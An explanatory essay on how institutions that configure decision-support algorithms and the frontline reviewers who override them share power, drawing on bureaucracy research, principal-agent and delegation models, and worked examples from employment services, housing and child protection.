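# How institutions and frontline reviewers share power over algorithmic decisions

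## Who chooses the algorithm and who decides the case

Public bodies, courts and hospitals use algorithms to help make decisions about individual people, such as which job seeker gets a place on a training course, which defendant goes home before trial and which patient a doctor should see first. In many of these settings, a central body chooses the algorithm and sets it up, and a caseworker, judge or doctor then looks at its output and decides the case. This practice is especially common in American criminal justice. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools before trial.

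The institution is the central body that sets the goals and chooses, configures and deploys the algorithm. The reviewer is the domain expert who sees the output and makes the final decision on each case. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024), which models the relation between the two mathematically, calls them the strategic and practical decision-makers. Either role can involve several people. An employment service has many advisers, each perhaps covering one district, and a ministry, an agency's managers and a software supplier may share the institution's role. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train a model, so they buy one or adopt a public one, usually built for a different population.

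### One case from start to finish

In an invented example, a 52-year-old warehouse clerk who has just lost his job goes to an employment office. The office's database holds facts about him, called features, such as his age, schooling, previous jobs and whether he looks after a relative. The algorithm uses these to produce a prediction, which is an estimate of a fact or outcome. Here it estimates a 35% probability that he will find work within three months. A rule chosen by the office converts that number into a recommendation, which is an action, in this case offering him a training course. His adviser reads the recommendation, talks to him and makes the final decision. If she decides against the course, that is an override. The outcome is whether he has a job some months later.

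These steps follow the scheme of Tschiatschek and colleagues, who also used employment services as their running example. The scheme includes private information, which the adviser may have but the algorithm lacks. For example, the clerk may mention in the interview that a former employer has promised him a job in March, which the database has no field to record. Such information is a large part of the reason to have an adviser at all. But private information also includes attributes such as race or gender where the law bars the office from processing them. The adviser may well see these, and they can influence her without her intending it.

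The office's records of decisions and outcomes then become the data for the next model, so an adviser's choices this year can affect next year's predictions.

### Why a prediction is not yet a recommendation

The clerk's 35% score is accurate if about 35 in 100 people who get it find work in time. The advice to train him follows from that score only once someone has decided what training places are for. An office that wants to help people with the poorest prospects might offer a course to everyone below 40%, including him. An office that would rather spend its money where a little help makes the difference might reserve places for people between 40% and 70%, which would exclude him even though his score is the same.

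A cut-off implies a judgment about how much a wasted place matters relative to a useful one. Let *p* be the probability that a person finds work unaided. Suppose a course is worth *b* when it goes to someone who would have stayed unemployed, and wastes *c* when it goes to someone who would have found work anyway. The expected gain is (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*, which is positive when *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). An office that weighs the two equally should set its cut-off at 50%, while a cut-off of 40% implies that a wasted place counts one and a half times as heavily as a useful one. Better prediction cannot settle that weighting. The same problem arises in medicine. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) cites recommendations on colorectal cancer screening that imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. It also quotes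 a complaint by Kleinberg and colleagues, from a 2018 study of bail, that machine-learning work tends to neglect the step from prediction to decision.

The calculation assumes that a course does equal good to everyone who would otherwise stay unemployed, which is doubtful. People with poor job prospects may not be the ones who benefit most from training, and an algorithm can try to estimate that benefit directly. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool suggesting the programme with the best estimated effect for each job seeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

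A display that shows only predictions can still imply a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes several displays for clinicians choosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs. One showed only the patient's overall risk. Another recalculated the risk after the clinician picked a treatment and highlighted statistically significant differences, so a clinician could work out which treatment had the best predicted outcome even though the display didn't name one. Simply showing how many earlier clinicians chose each treatment also comes close to giving advice.

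### From no algorithm to full automation

The employment office could stop at any of several points. Without an algorithm, advisers still could not decide freely, because most offices would fall back on written priority rules. In American housing assistance, for instance, the priority categories mix health needs and local ties with traditional ideas about who deserves help. Liu and colleagues, using a term from Johnson and Zhang, call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual", and it is the fair comparison for any algorithm.

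The office could show advisers the prediction and leave the conclusion to them, add a recommendation, or let the software decide and send out the letter. Røhl (2023), in *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, describes much the same continuum, from systems that gather and present data, through systems that also suggest a decision, to automation with no official involved. *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* uses a finer classification of six types and treats each as a different division of authority between civil servants and the system.

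A single agency can automate some decisions and leave others to staff. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a case as possible fraud or because the case had a foreign element and the data were insufficient. The software therefore also determined which families' cases staff would review. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, found many systems whose stated purpose is to help staff prioritise. Analysts there still choose whether to escalate a file or dismiss a flag, but much of the influence on the result has moved to the earlier step where the system sorts the files that deserve attention from those that can wait.

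### Discretion at the front line and in the software

Discretion is the reviewer's freedom to choose between permitted decisions in a case, and political scientists were studying it long before caseworkers had risk scores. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who deal constantly with citizens, work fairly independently and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), makes the stronger claim that these workers' routines and shortcuts in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature intended. Tighter rules do not prevent this, because many situations are too complicated for a script and the public wants officials to consider a person's circumstances as well as the category they fall into.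 Rules can also be so numerous and contradictory that staff have to choose which ones to enforce.

Institutions now try to do by algorithm what the Boston Housing Authority, in Lipsky's account, tried to do by rule. In December 1968 the authority adopted a procedure to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the procedure, particularly for its effect on the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They coached those applicants on how to qualify as emergencies and found their files while other files stayed lost. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work. Doctors in the Veterans Administration hospitals also bent their rules, but in a kinder way. They listed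 patients as awaiting admission so that they could treat them as outpatients, which the regulations otherwise forbade. Frontline staff defeated the institution's purpose in both places, and whether they were right to do so depends on what that purpose was.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) later argued that computers were ending this kind of power, at least in some agencies. It traced the history of student grants in the Netherlands, where officials once had enormous latitude. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s the officer could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks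 typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. The paper calls this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, staff no longer routinely handle individual cases, and discretion belongs to the designers who turn a statute into code. Those designers have to decide what vague terms mean. In the student finance system, they built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected.

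The claim was limited to agencies that process thousands of cases under if-then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. Later evidence is mixed. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in such agencies still had discretion to interpret, though it was no longer visible. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, suggest an explanation based on the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier. In a French industrial monopoly that Crozier studied, rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns, so the maintenance crew held the power. On this view, discretion collects wherever people remain uncertain about how the algorithm operates. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion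 in Urban Governance*, doubt that one side must lose power, and think AI can strengthen the decisions of both frontline staff and managers.

Street-level bureaucrats have not vanished where a judge or social worker still decides each case. But the 2002 argument still holds in a more modest form: whoever sets the cut-off influences every case before a reviewer opens the first file.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

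The clerk's adviser has the right to refuse him a course, but she may not control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens.

Their theory deals with a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has somewhat different aims and knows things the principal does not. Here the employment office is the principal and its advisers are the agents. Managers cannot sit in on every interview. They want results across the whole district, while an adviser may care more about getting through the day's appointments, or about the person they are interviewing.

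In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each must put in effort to raise that probability. An informed boss picks the project she prefers. If their interests overlap enough, an uninformed boss does better to approve an informed subordinate's proposal than to guess. The subordinate then has the real authority, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the boss is informed one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate effectively decides 72% of the time, although the boss could overrule him every time. The boss's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, less the cost of her effort, where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project and α is the fraction of that value she can expect when the subordinate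 chooses. Overload and urgency both lower *E*.

With algorithmic advice, the roles are reversed. The software configured by the institution makes the proposal, and the reviewer signs it off. An adviser with six minutes per client is therefore in the position of the overloaded boss, and real authority passes to whoever set up the recommendation. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s had reached this point, as they were formally responsible for each assessment but in practice pressed a button. An adviser with time and good private information keeps more control. The analogy is loose because an algorithm has no interests of its own, so α has to measure how well the institution's settings fit the reviewer's aims.

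Control can also lie with the vendor that supplies the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines organisations that buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to support decisions. A prediction is one input among others, whereas a language model proposes an action and gives reasons for it, and managers short of time may adopt the proposal whole. Park separates three levels of control: the vendor trains the model towards certain values, the organisation writes the prompts and designs the workflow, and the user asks the question and judges the answer. The organisation cannot undo the vendor's training. In Park's experiments with an open-weight model, that training made the model substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context justified doing so.

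### A thousand job seekers

At the invented office, the algorithm has scored 1,000 people and recommended training for 300. The advisers remove 40 of the 300 and add 10 from the other 700.

| Recommendation | Job seekers | Advisers followed it | Advisers overrode it | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 300 | 260 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Do not train | 700 | 690 | 10 | 1.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

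The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. It doesn't show which kinds of recommendations they reject. The advisers' overall rate was only 5%, but they were more than nine times as likely to reject a "train" recommendation as a "do not train" one, and they cut the programme by a tenth, from 300 people to 270. A second office with the same recommendations could also override 5% of them but train 320 people, by removing 15 and adding 35.

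Even the separate rates do not show whose goals the final decisions served. If the office wanted 300 people trained as a matter of policy, the realised objective, meaning the goals that the final decisions in fact serve, may have drifted towards the advisers' own ideas about who should get a course. Or the advisers may have served the office's goals better than its algorithm did. The rates also do not show whether the 50 changes were right. The 40 people removed could include both the clerk with a job waiting in March and someone whom an adviser wrongly took for unmotivated. Nor do the rates show whether the advisers knew why the algorithm had picked these 300, or whether the office ever learned why the advisers removed 40 of them. If one of the 40 is still out of work a year later, and the course would have helped, it is unclear whether the adviser who removed him, the managers who let her,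 or the firm that supplied the model is responsible.

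## How much control the institution keeps

The advisers at the invented employment office changed only one recommendation in twenty, and the training programme still shrank by a tenth. Tschiatschek and colleagues built their model to study shifts of this kind. It starts with the institution's objective:

*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁ρ₁(*A*) + … + *w*ₗρₗ(*A*)

Here *A* is an algorithm, and *g*(*A*) measures how well it does its main job, such as predicting who will stay unemployed. Each ρ is a statistic about the population, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each *w* is the weight the institution gives that statistic. The institution deploys the available algorithm with the highest *F*. Reviewers then change some of the recommended treatments. The realised objective depends on their final decisions, so the *F* the institution calculated in advance may be too high or too low.

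Few ministries write their goals down as a mathematical objective. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest interviewing managers about their aims and how much each one matters, drafting an objective from the answers, and revising it until it reflects what the managers want.

### Reviewers who can change anything

If reviewers are free to change every recommendation, the institution has no control over the objective that final decisions serve. A reviewer can ignore the algorithm and decide all her cases herself, so any pattern of final decisions remains possible whichever algorithm the institution chooses.

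"No control" here means that the office can't guarantee what an adviser decides. It may still have plenty of influence, because an adviser with six minutes per client will probably accept most of what she sees. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) finds that a designer who can affect a judge's decisions only through recommendations can still steer the judge, within limits.

### A cap on overrides, and the wrong algorithm

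Suppose the office now caps overrides at a share ε of all cases. It can still buy the wrong algorithm if it ignores what its advisers will do. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove this by constructing an example, illustrated here with simple numbers. The office cares only about accuracy and has 1,000 job seekers, and its advisers may change 5% of the recommendations, or 50. Algorithm A1 is 82% accurate and A2 is 80% accurate, but the advisers can recognise and repair 50 of A2's errors and none of A1's. An office that compares only the algorithms' own accuracy would buy A1, although A2 would be 85% accurate after the advisers' repairs.

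| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the algorithm alone | 180 | 200 |
| Errors the advisers repair | 0 | 50 |
| Errors that remain | 180 | 150 |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 85% |
| Final accuracy if all 50 overrides are mistakes | 77% | 75% |

An office that compared only the algorithms would buy A1 and end up three points lower than it could have. This can happen whenever the gap between two algorithms is smaller than the share of cases that reviewers may change.

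The two could differ like this if A2 mostly makes errors about people who already have a job offer, which an adviser can learn in an interview, while A1 mostly makes errors about people whose next employer is about to close, which neither the adviser nor the person being interviewed knows. The advisers must also choose their overrides well. Each override either corrects an error or creates one, so if they use all 50, at least 36 must be correct for A2 to beat A1.

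The proof shows only that such a case can exist, but other research suggests that it is more than a curiosity. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts a recommendation or works the case out alone. A correct decision adds 1 to the score, a mistake subtracts β, and working alone subtracts λ for the effort. Someone who is right with probability *a* when working alone should accept a recommendation only if the algorithm's confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, this threshold is 75%. Below it, the person works the case out alone, so the algorithm's accuracy doesn't affect the result. A designer can therefore get better results by improving the model on cases where people will accept its recommendations, even if its overall accuracy falls.

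The gain was harder to get in practice. The researchers retrained models for this purpose on six datasets and simulated the person. On hospital records used to predict deaths, the expected value of the team's decisions rose from 0.694 to 0.760 when calculated from a linear model's own probabilities. But the value fell from 0.800 to 0.765 when they counted actual right and wrong answers, and by that measure the retrained linear models did worse on five of the six datasets. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found better linear models for four of the six, which suggests that the usual training methods often missed a better model that existed.

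*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reported team accuracy up to 9% higher than with a model optimised for its own accuracy. It combined specialised models, each less accurate alone than that model. No single model could both earn people's trust by agreeing with them and correct them by disagreeing. An office choosing between A1 and A2 would learn more from a trial with its own advisers than from the vendors' accuracy figures.

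### Choosing for the worst case

An office that can't predict its advisers could prepare for the worst they might do. Tschiatschek and colleagues write this as

*A*\* = arg max over *A* of [ min over π in Π(*A*) of *F*(π) ]

where π is a pattern of final decisions and Π(*A*) contains every pattern that reviewers could reach from *A*'s recommendations. For each algorithm, the office works out the most damaging set of overrides its rules permit. It then buys the algorithm whose worst result is the least bad.

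In the example, the worst case is that all 50 overrides are mistakes, which leaves A1 at 77% and A2 at 75%. The cautious office buys A1, which is again the wrong choice if its advisers are competent. When accuracy is the only goal, this method does not change the algorithms' ranking, because the worst case takes the same five points off each one.

The method becomes useful when overrides can do more damage under one algorithm than under another. Suppose the office also insists on training at least 40 carers, meaning people who look after a relative. A1 recommends 70 of them and A2 recommends 100. If advisers used all 50 overrides against carers, 20 would remain under A1, which is below the minimum, and 50 under A2. An office that cared enough about the minimum would accept A2's lower accuracy. Without a cap on overrides, the worst case is identical for every algorithm, so the method can't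 help the office choose between them.

### Reviewers with a goal of their own

Conflict is more likely to come from two defensible goals than from advisers trying to do as much damage as possible, which they seldom do. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies such a conflict in homelessness services. The official rule is often to help the neediest household first, but managers judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed, which gives caseworkers a reason to prefer whoever would benefit most.

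In one model, two households arrive in each period and there is one place. The rule gives it to the household that is worse off. A caseworker can override the rule only *K* times over *T* periods, so she has to decide whether to use an override now or save it. Suppose each period is a day and she has one override left for today and tomorrow. On half of all days, the less needy household would benefit more, by an average of six extra months of stable housing. Saving the override for tomorrow is therefore worth three months on average, so she should use it today only if the gain is at least three months.

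If every benefit doubled, the caseworker's threshold for overriding would double too, and she would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, across a broad class of distributions of benefits. When she should override depends on the shape of the distribution. She should save her overrides if a few rare cases bring enormous gains, and use them early if most gains are similar. An institution therefore can't tell from the override rate how large the benefits of the overrides are. And because she uses them where they do most for her own goal, overrides under a 5% cap can shift the realised objective further than the same number of random changes would.

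The model treats the cap as a fixed number. To see what limits caseworkers in practice, Pokharel and colleagues used records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers, without advice from an algorithm, placed households in either emergency shelter or the scarcer transitional housing. They used a small decision tree to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 facts about each household, and counted departures from it. When the rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of choosing shelter instead if about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. This suggests that a shortage of vacancies limits reviewers, as rules do, so an institution may loosen the limits on its staff by adding places. As the researchers acknowledge, though, any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict the same result.

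### Simulated reviewers and housing records

Tschiatschek and colleagues ran three simulations to see how much reviewers could change. They used 506 records of housing around Boston instead of data on job seekers, partly because most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals. Their model predicts whether homes are worth more or less than the median. The institution wants predictions that do not favour places with a particular proportion of Black residents or a particular property tax rate. The penalty for race is zero if the places classed as expensive have, on average, the same proportion of Black residents as the whole dataset, and the penalty for tax works the same way. The institution gives race a weight of 0.5 and tax 0.25.

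In the first simulation, a wide range of other weight pairs produced almost the same decisions, differing in no more than 1% of cases, or about five records in 506. The paper concludes that a reviewer who changes very few decisions can make the institution's intent less clear, since those few changes are compatible with quite different values. The result can also be read as reassuring for the institution, because if very different weights lead to nearly the same decisions, the exact weights matter little to most people. How much control the institution has lost then depends on who is in the 1% and how much those decisions matter to them.

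The second simulation models well-meaning, experienced reviewers. The researchers changed a growing number of randomly chosen decisions to match the outcomes in the data, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Both penalties got worse as the corrections accumulated. The institution had deliberately given up some accuracy to weaken the link with race and tax, and each correction undid part of that trade. An adviser who relies on her experience of who usually finds work could do the same. If employers used to turn away carers, her corrections would make the recommendations more accurate but would also perpetuate that exclusion.

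In the third simulation, the researchers split the records into two groups by the proportion of Black residents, as if each group had its own local reviewer. They compared three strategies on records not used to train the models, and a lower penalty meant a better result.

| Strategy | Penalty for race | Penalty for tax | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the institution's objective across all records | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
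| Correct local decisions towards past outcomes | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Pursue the institution's objective within each group | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe the global strategy as the best trade-off and warn that local strategies can upset it, but their results give little support for this. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the penalties add up to about 4.18 for the global strategy and 3.94 for reviewers who pursued the same objective locally. The local reviewers therefore did slightly better on the institution's own values. They were also slightly more accurate, although the differences are small compared with the standard errors. The low accuracy of all three strategies is a bigger problem. On a task split at the median, random guessing is right about half the time. Two of the strategies did worse than that and the third did barely better,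 so it is hard to learn much from them about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

The simulations used other classifiers or random corrections in place of human reviewers, and the decisions were about house prices. The results show that a few changes can matter for an institution's values, but they can't show how many changes real caseworkers would make, or in which direction.

### Why good local decisions can miss a common goal

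The argument for coordination doesn't depend on that table. In the model, each reviewer sees only her own part of the population, but the institution's goal concerns the whole. The best decisions for each part, taken together, are generally not the best decisions for everyone.

Suppose an office wants men and women across a city to have the same chance of a training place. Its northern branch serves 80 men and 20 women and has places for half of them. Its southern branch serves 20 men and 80 women and has places for one in ten. The adviser at each branch treats men and women alike, so 40 men and 10 women get places in the north, and 2 men and 8 women get places in the south. Across the city, 42 of the 100 men get a place, but only 18 of the 100 women do.

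Neither adviser would notice this in her own files. Even if someone told her, she could correct it only by favouring women in her branch, and she would need to know what her colleague was doing to avoid overcorrecting. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose showing reviewers running statistics on everyone's decisions. In this example, a simpler remedy is to divide the places differently, which only the office can do.

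### Working out which goals the decisions served

An institution can try to recover the realised objective from the final decisions. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) describes a way to do this by finding the weights on different people's welfare that would make a given set of decisions the best possible. If a treatment costs *c* and raises a person's income by *y*, giving it to them makes sense only when the weight on that person is at least *c*/*y*.

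Suppose a course costs €2,000 and raises the later income of younger job seekers by €4,000 and that of older ones by €1,000. If advisers send older people on the course and turn younger people away, they must in effect be giving each euro gained by an older person a weight of at least 2 and each euro gained by a younger person a weight of at most 0.5, which is at least a fourfold difference. Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as a measure of people's effective social power. An office could compare them with the weights it intended, and Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest a similar check on individual reviewers.

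The method needs good estimates of the course's effect on each group, which offices often lack. It also attributes every decision to someone's values. If the advisers sent older people on the course because they wrongly believed it helped them most, the calculation would show a preference for older people that nobody held. Private information can cause the same error, since the advisers may have turned younger people away because they knew those people had jobs lined up.

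Even so, this approach starts from what happened to people, unlike audits of the algorithm alone. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague relationship with real outcomes.

### Whether the institution alone should set the goals

Tschiatschek and colleagues think the institution alone should have power over long-term goals. But they also say that the reviewer has to count as a political decision-maker to some extent, and they call their own view top-down and technocratic. Their model can't justify giving the institution sole power, because the mathematics works equally well whoever ought to be in charge. The usual defence is that the institution has a democratic mandate, reviewers have none of their own, and central goals make treatment consistent.

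The democratic argument is strongest for broad goals debated in public. A minister who decides that training should go to the long-term unemployed answers to parliament, and voters can remove the government. Staff at the Boston Housing Authority who quietly steered elderly white applicants around an integration plan had no comparable claim to be acting for the public.

The mandate weakens between the statute and the software. An agency manager or a supplier may choose whether the cut-off for a course is 40% or 50%, since Parliament does not vote on it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that the people who design and buy these systems have their own interests. They may prefer a measure that is cheap or easy to administer, even if its errors harm other people. They may also work hardest to reduce the errors that others would blame them for. For example, an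 office that fears headlines about wasted training places could tune its system to avoid waste and give less attention to the people it wrongly leaves out.

*Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that agencies that make policy need more internal democracy if a people is to govern itself, although this conflicts with the reason for having bureaucracies at all. An institution therefore has a good claim to pursue goals that a legislature has set, but a weaker claim to pursue goals that its managers and suppliers have added.

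The argument for consistency is that a job seeker's chances should not depend on which adviser he gets. An algorithm treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, and the two-branch example shows why some goals need central direction. But the clerk who has a job waiting in March may look identical in the database to a man with no prospects, and treating them alike helps neither. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls what is missing here individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it.

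Binns also sees a problem with his own position. If people apply judgment unevenly, individual justice becomes one more thing that some get and others don't. At the employment office, an articulate client might talk his adviser into a second look while a shy one gets whatever the software recommended. But consistency spreads mistakes, since a harsh cut-off affects everyone while a harsh adviser affects only one district. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) makes the related argument that AI systems in public administration often act like indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform.

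Reviewers such as the adviser are not elected. *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024) treats discretion as a permitted range of choices, and counts it as abuse when an employee resists a policy goal only because he disagrees with it. An adviser who removes the clerk from training because he has a job offer is serving the office's goal, while one who removes people because she thinks the state should not pay for training is trying to change it. The distinction is sensible, but an office can't use override rates to tell which of these two cases it has.

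Reviewers may have authority beyond what the institution chooses to give them. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that discretion is a core commitment of democratic government, provided that officials give reasons and answer for their decisions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that bureaucracies must look after society as well as carry out legislation, and that both tasks depend on officials who can act as moral agents.

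Professional duties also limit the institution's control. A doctor has obligations to her patient that the hospital did not create and can't cancel. The hospital may decide how many beds to open, but that doesn't entitle it to make her discharge someone who is too ill to leave. A judge must apply the law to each defendant, even if the county that bought the risk score would prefer a different decision. In many American states, judges are also elected, unlike the suppliers of risk scores.

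These arguments support a narrower claim than the one Tschiatschek and colleagues make. The institution should set goals that concern the whole population, since no reviewer can see all of it, and should state them openly enough for others to challenge them. Reviewers should be able to depart from a recommendation when the facts of a case or a professional duty require it, and should give their reasons. A reviewer who rejects a goal itself should tell the institution rather than work against it case by case, unless following the goal would break the law or seriously wrong the person concerned. That exception will sometimes be hard to apply, and some reviewers will abuse it.

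Kasy and Abebe would still object that this divides power between two groups of officials and leaves out the people affected by their decisions. They ask who gets to pick the objective, and show that common tests of fairness don't address that question. One such test is predictive parity, which in criminal cases requires that the defendants an algorithm labels high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. An algorithm that predicts perfectly and is used to pursue its owner's objective without constraint passes automatically, however unequal the results.

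To illustrate this, they used data on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They estimated jail time under two hypothetical versions of the score. One lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores by a point. The other predicted reoffending perfectly. Only the perfect score passed the fairness test, yet the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants was about 23 days with it and about 12 days with the adjusted score. The estimates depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features but different scores were otherwise comparable. If they are roughly right, a court whose judges always followed the perfect score would have kept full control of its objective, but the gap would have been nearly twice as large as with the adjusted score.

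## When the final decision should go to the reviewer

An institution can act directly on the algorithm's prediction in some cases and leave the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer has private information that could improve the decision, but she may use it to pursue priorities that differ from the institution's.

Economists call this the delegation problem. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces it to Bengt Holmström's 1978 doctoral thesis. In his version, a principal cannot pay an agent according to results, so she limits the actions he may choose from. The agent then sees the facts and picks the permitted action he likes best. For example, a child protection agency whose staff tend to visit families too late could require a visit within five days and let them choose the day. Holmström worked out when a single range like this is the best rule. He also showed that the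 principal should allow more discretion when the agent's preferences are closer to her own.

A yes-or-no decision leaves no range to adjust. The institution either makes the choice itself or lets the reviewer make it.

### Two cut-offs and the gap between them

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models the choice of who makes the final decision. The right decision depends on an unknown fact, such as whether a child is suffering harm at home. The institution and the reviewer both see the algorithm's signal, here a risk score, but only the reviewer sees a second signal, which represents her private information. After seeing the score, the institution either acts on it or hands the case to the reviewer, who decides using both signals.

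The institution and the reviewer each have a cut-off, the probability above which they would act. The range between the two cut-offs is the disagreement interval. In an invented example, a child protection agency would investigate a family if the probability of harm is above 30%, while its worker would do so only above 50%. Between 30% and 50%, the agency wants an investigation and the worker does not. Her cut-off may be higher because she finds investigations burdensome, or because she has seen what a needless one does to a family.

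The agency's cut-off fits a scale on which investigating a family where a child is suffering harm earns 7 points, a needless investigation loses 3, and leaving a family alone counts as 0. If the probability of harm is *p*, an investigation is worth 10*p* − 3 points on average. Suppose a report's score implies a 40% probability. If the agency investigates at once, it can expect 1 point. If it hands the case to the worker, the result depends on how much the worker's own information can change the estimate.

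| Worker's possible estimates | What she does | Agency's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% or 70% | Investigates at 70% | 1.8 |
| 35% or 45% | Never investigates | 0 |
| 15% or 45% | Never investigates | 0 |

Delegation helps in the first row because the worker drops the families the agency would also drop if it knew what she knows, and investigates the others. In the second row, she makes the same decision whatever she learns, and the agency loses an investigation it wanted. Xu proves that delegation makes the institution better off only if the reviewer's two possible estimates lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. The estimates must therefore differ by more than the interval's width, which is 20 points here. A large enough difference does not guarantee a benefit, though. In the third row, the estimates are 15% and 45%, which are 30 points apart, but the worker would still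 investigate neither family.

### A better-informed reviewer can make things worse

Now suppose the score implies 60%, so the worker and the agency would both investigate. If the worker has little information of her own, her estimate moves only to 55% or 65%. She always investigates, and the agency gets 3 points on average. If she becomes better at questioning callers, her estimate might move to 45% or 75%. At 45% she closes the case, although the agency would still have investigated, and the average falls to 2.25 points. If she became better still and her estimate moved to 25% or 95%, the average would rise to 3.25 points.

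So even good training in interviewing can make an agency's results worse. According to Xu, this can happen only when both sides initially agree on an action, the institution favours that action more than the reviewer does, and the institution hands the case over regardless. An institution that can keep such cases is never worse off with a better-informed reviewer.

### Why the most informative algorithm may not be the best

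The choice between algorithms A1 and A2 depended on which errors advisers could correct. In Xu's model, a score also changes how the reviewer interprets her own information, which is another reason to look beyond accuracy.

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 reports, and 2,600 of them involve ongoing harm to children. The worker's private signal is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is harm. The most accurate algorithm available gives a high score to 2,000 reports, of which 70% involve harm, and a low score to the other 8,000, of which 15% do. Without an algorithm, an alarming phone call would raise the worker's estimate of the chance of harm from 26% to 58%, and she would investigate. If she sees a low score, the same call raises her estimate from 15% to only 41%. Because 41% is inside the disagreement interval, she closes the case.

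| Arrangement | Harmful cases investigated | Needless investigations | Agency's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate algorithm, agency acts on every score | 1,400 | 600 | 8,000 |
| Most accurate algorithm, worker decides every case | 1,120 | 120 | 7,480 |
| No algorithm, worker decides every case | 2,080 | 1,480 | 10,120 |
| Blurred algorithm, agency investigates high scores, worker decides the rest | 2,248 | 1,768 | 10,432 |
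| Most accurate algorithm, worker decides every case with the agency's cut-off | 2,360 | 1,960 | 10,640 |

The second row combines a blanket human-in-the-loop rule with the best predictor. By the agency's standard, this combination does worse than either the algorithm or the worker alone. Xu proves that cases of both kinds exist unless the two cut-offs coincide or the reviewer's signal can settle the matter beyond doubt, but does not prove that they are common. With this worker, the agency gains by delegating when the score implies a probability between 20% and about 63%, and by deciding for itself between about 63% and 80%. Outside those ranges, the worker would make the same decision as the agency would from the score alone.

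Xu cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, as a rule that forces institutions to always delegate. This is a broad reading of the requirement, since a person can oversee a system without deciding every case.

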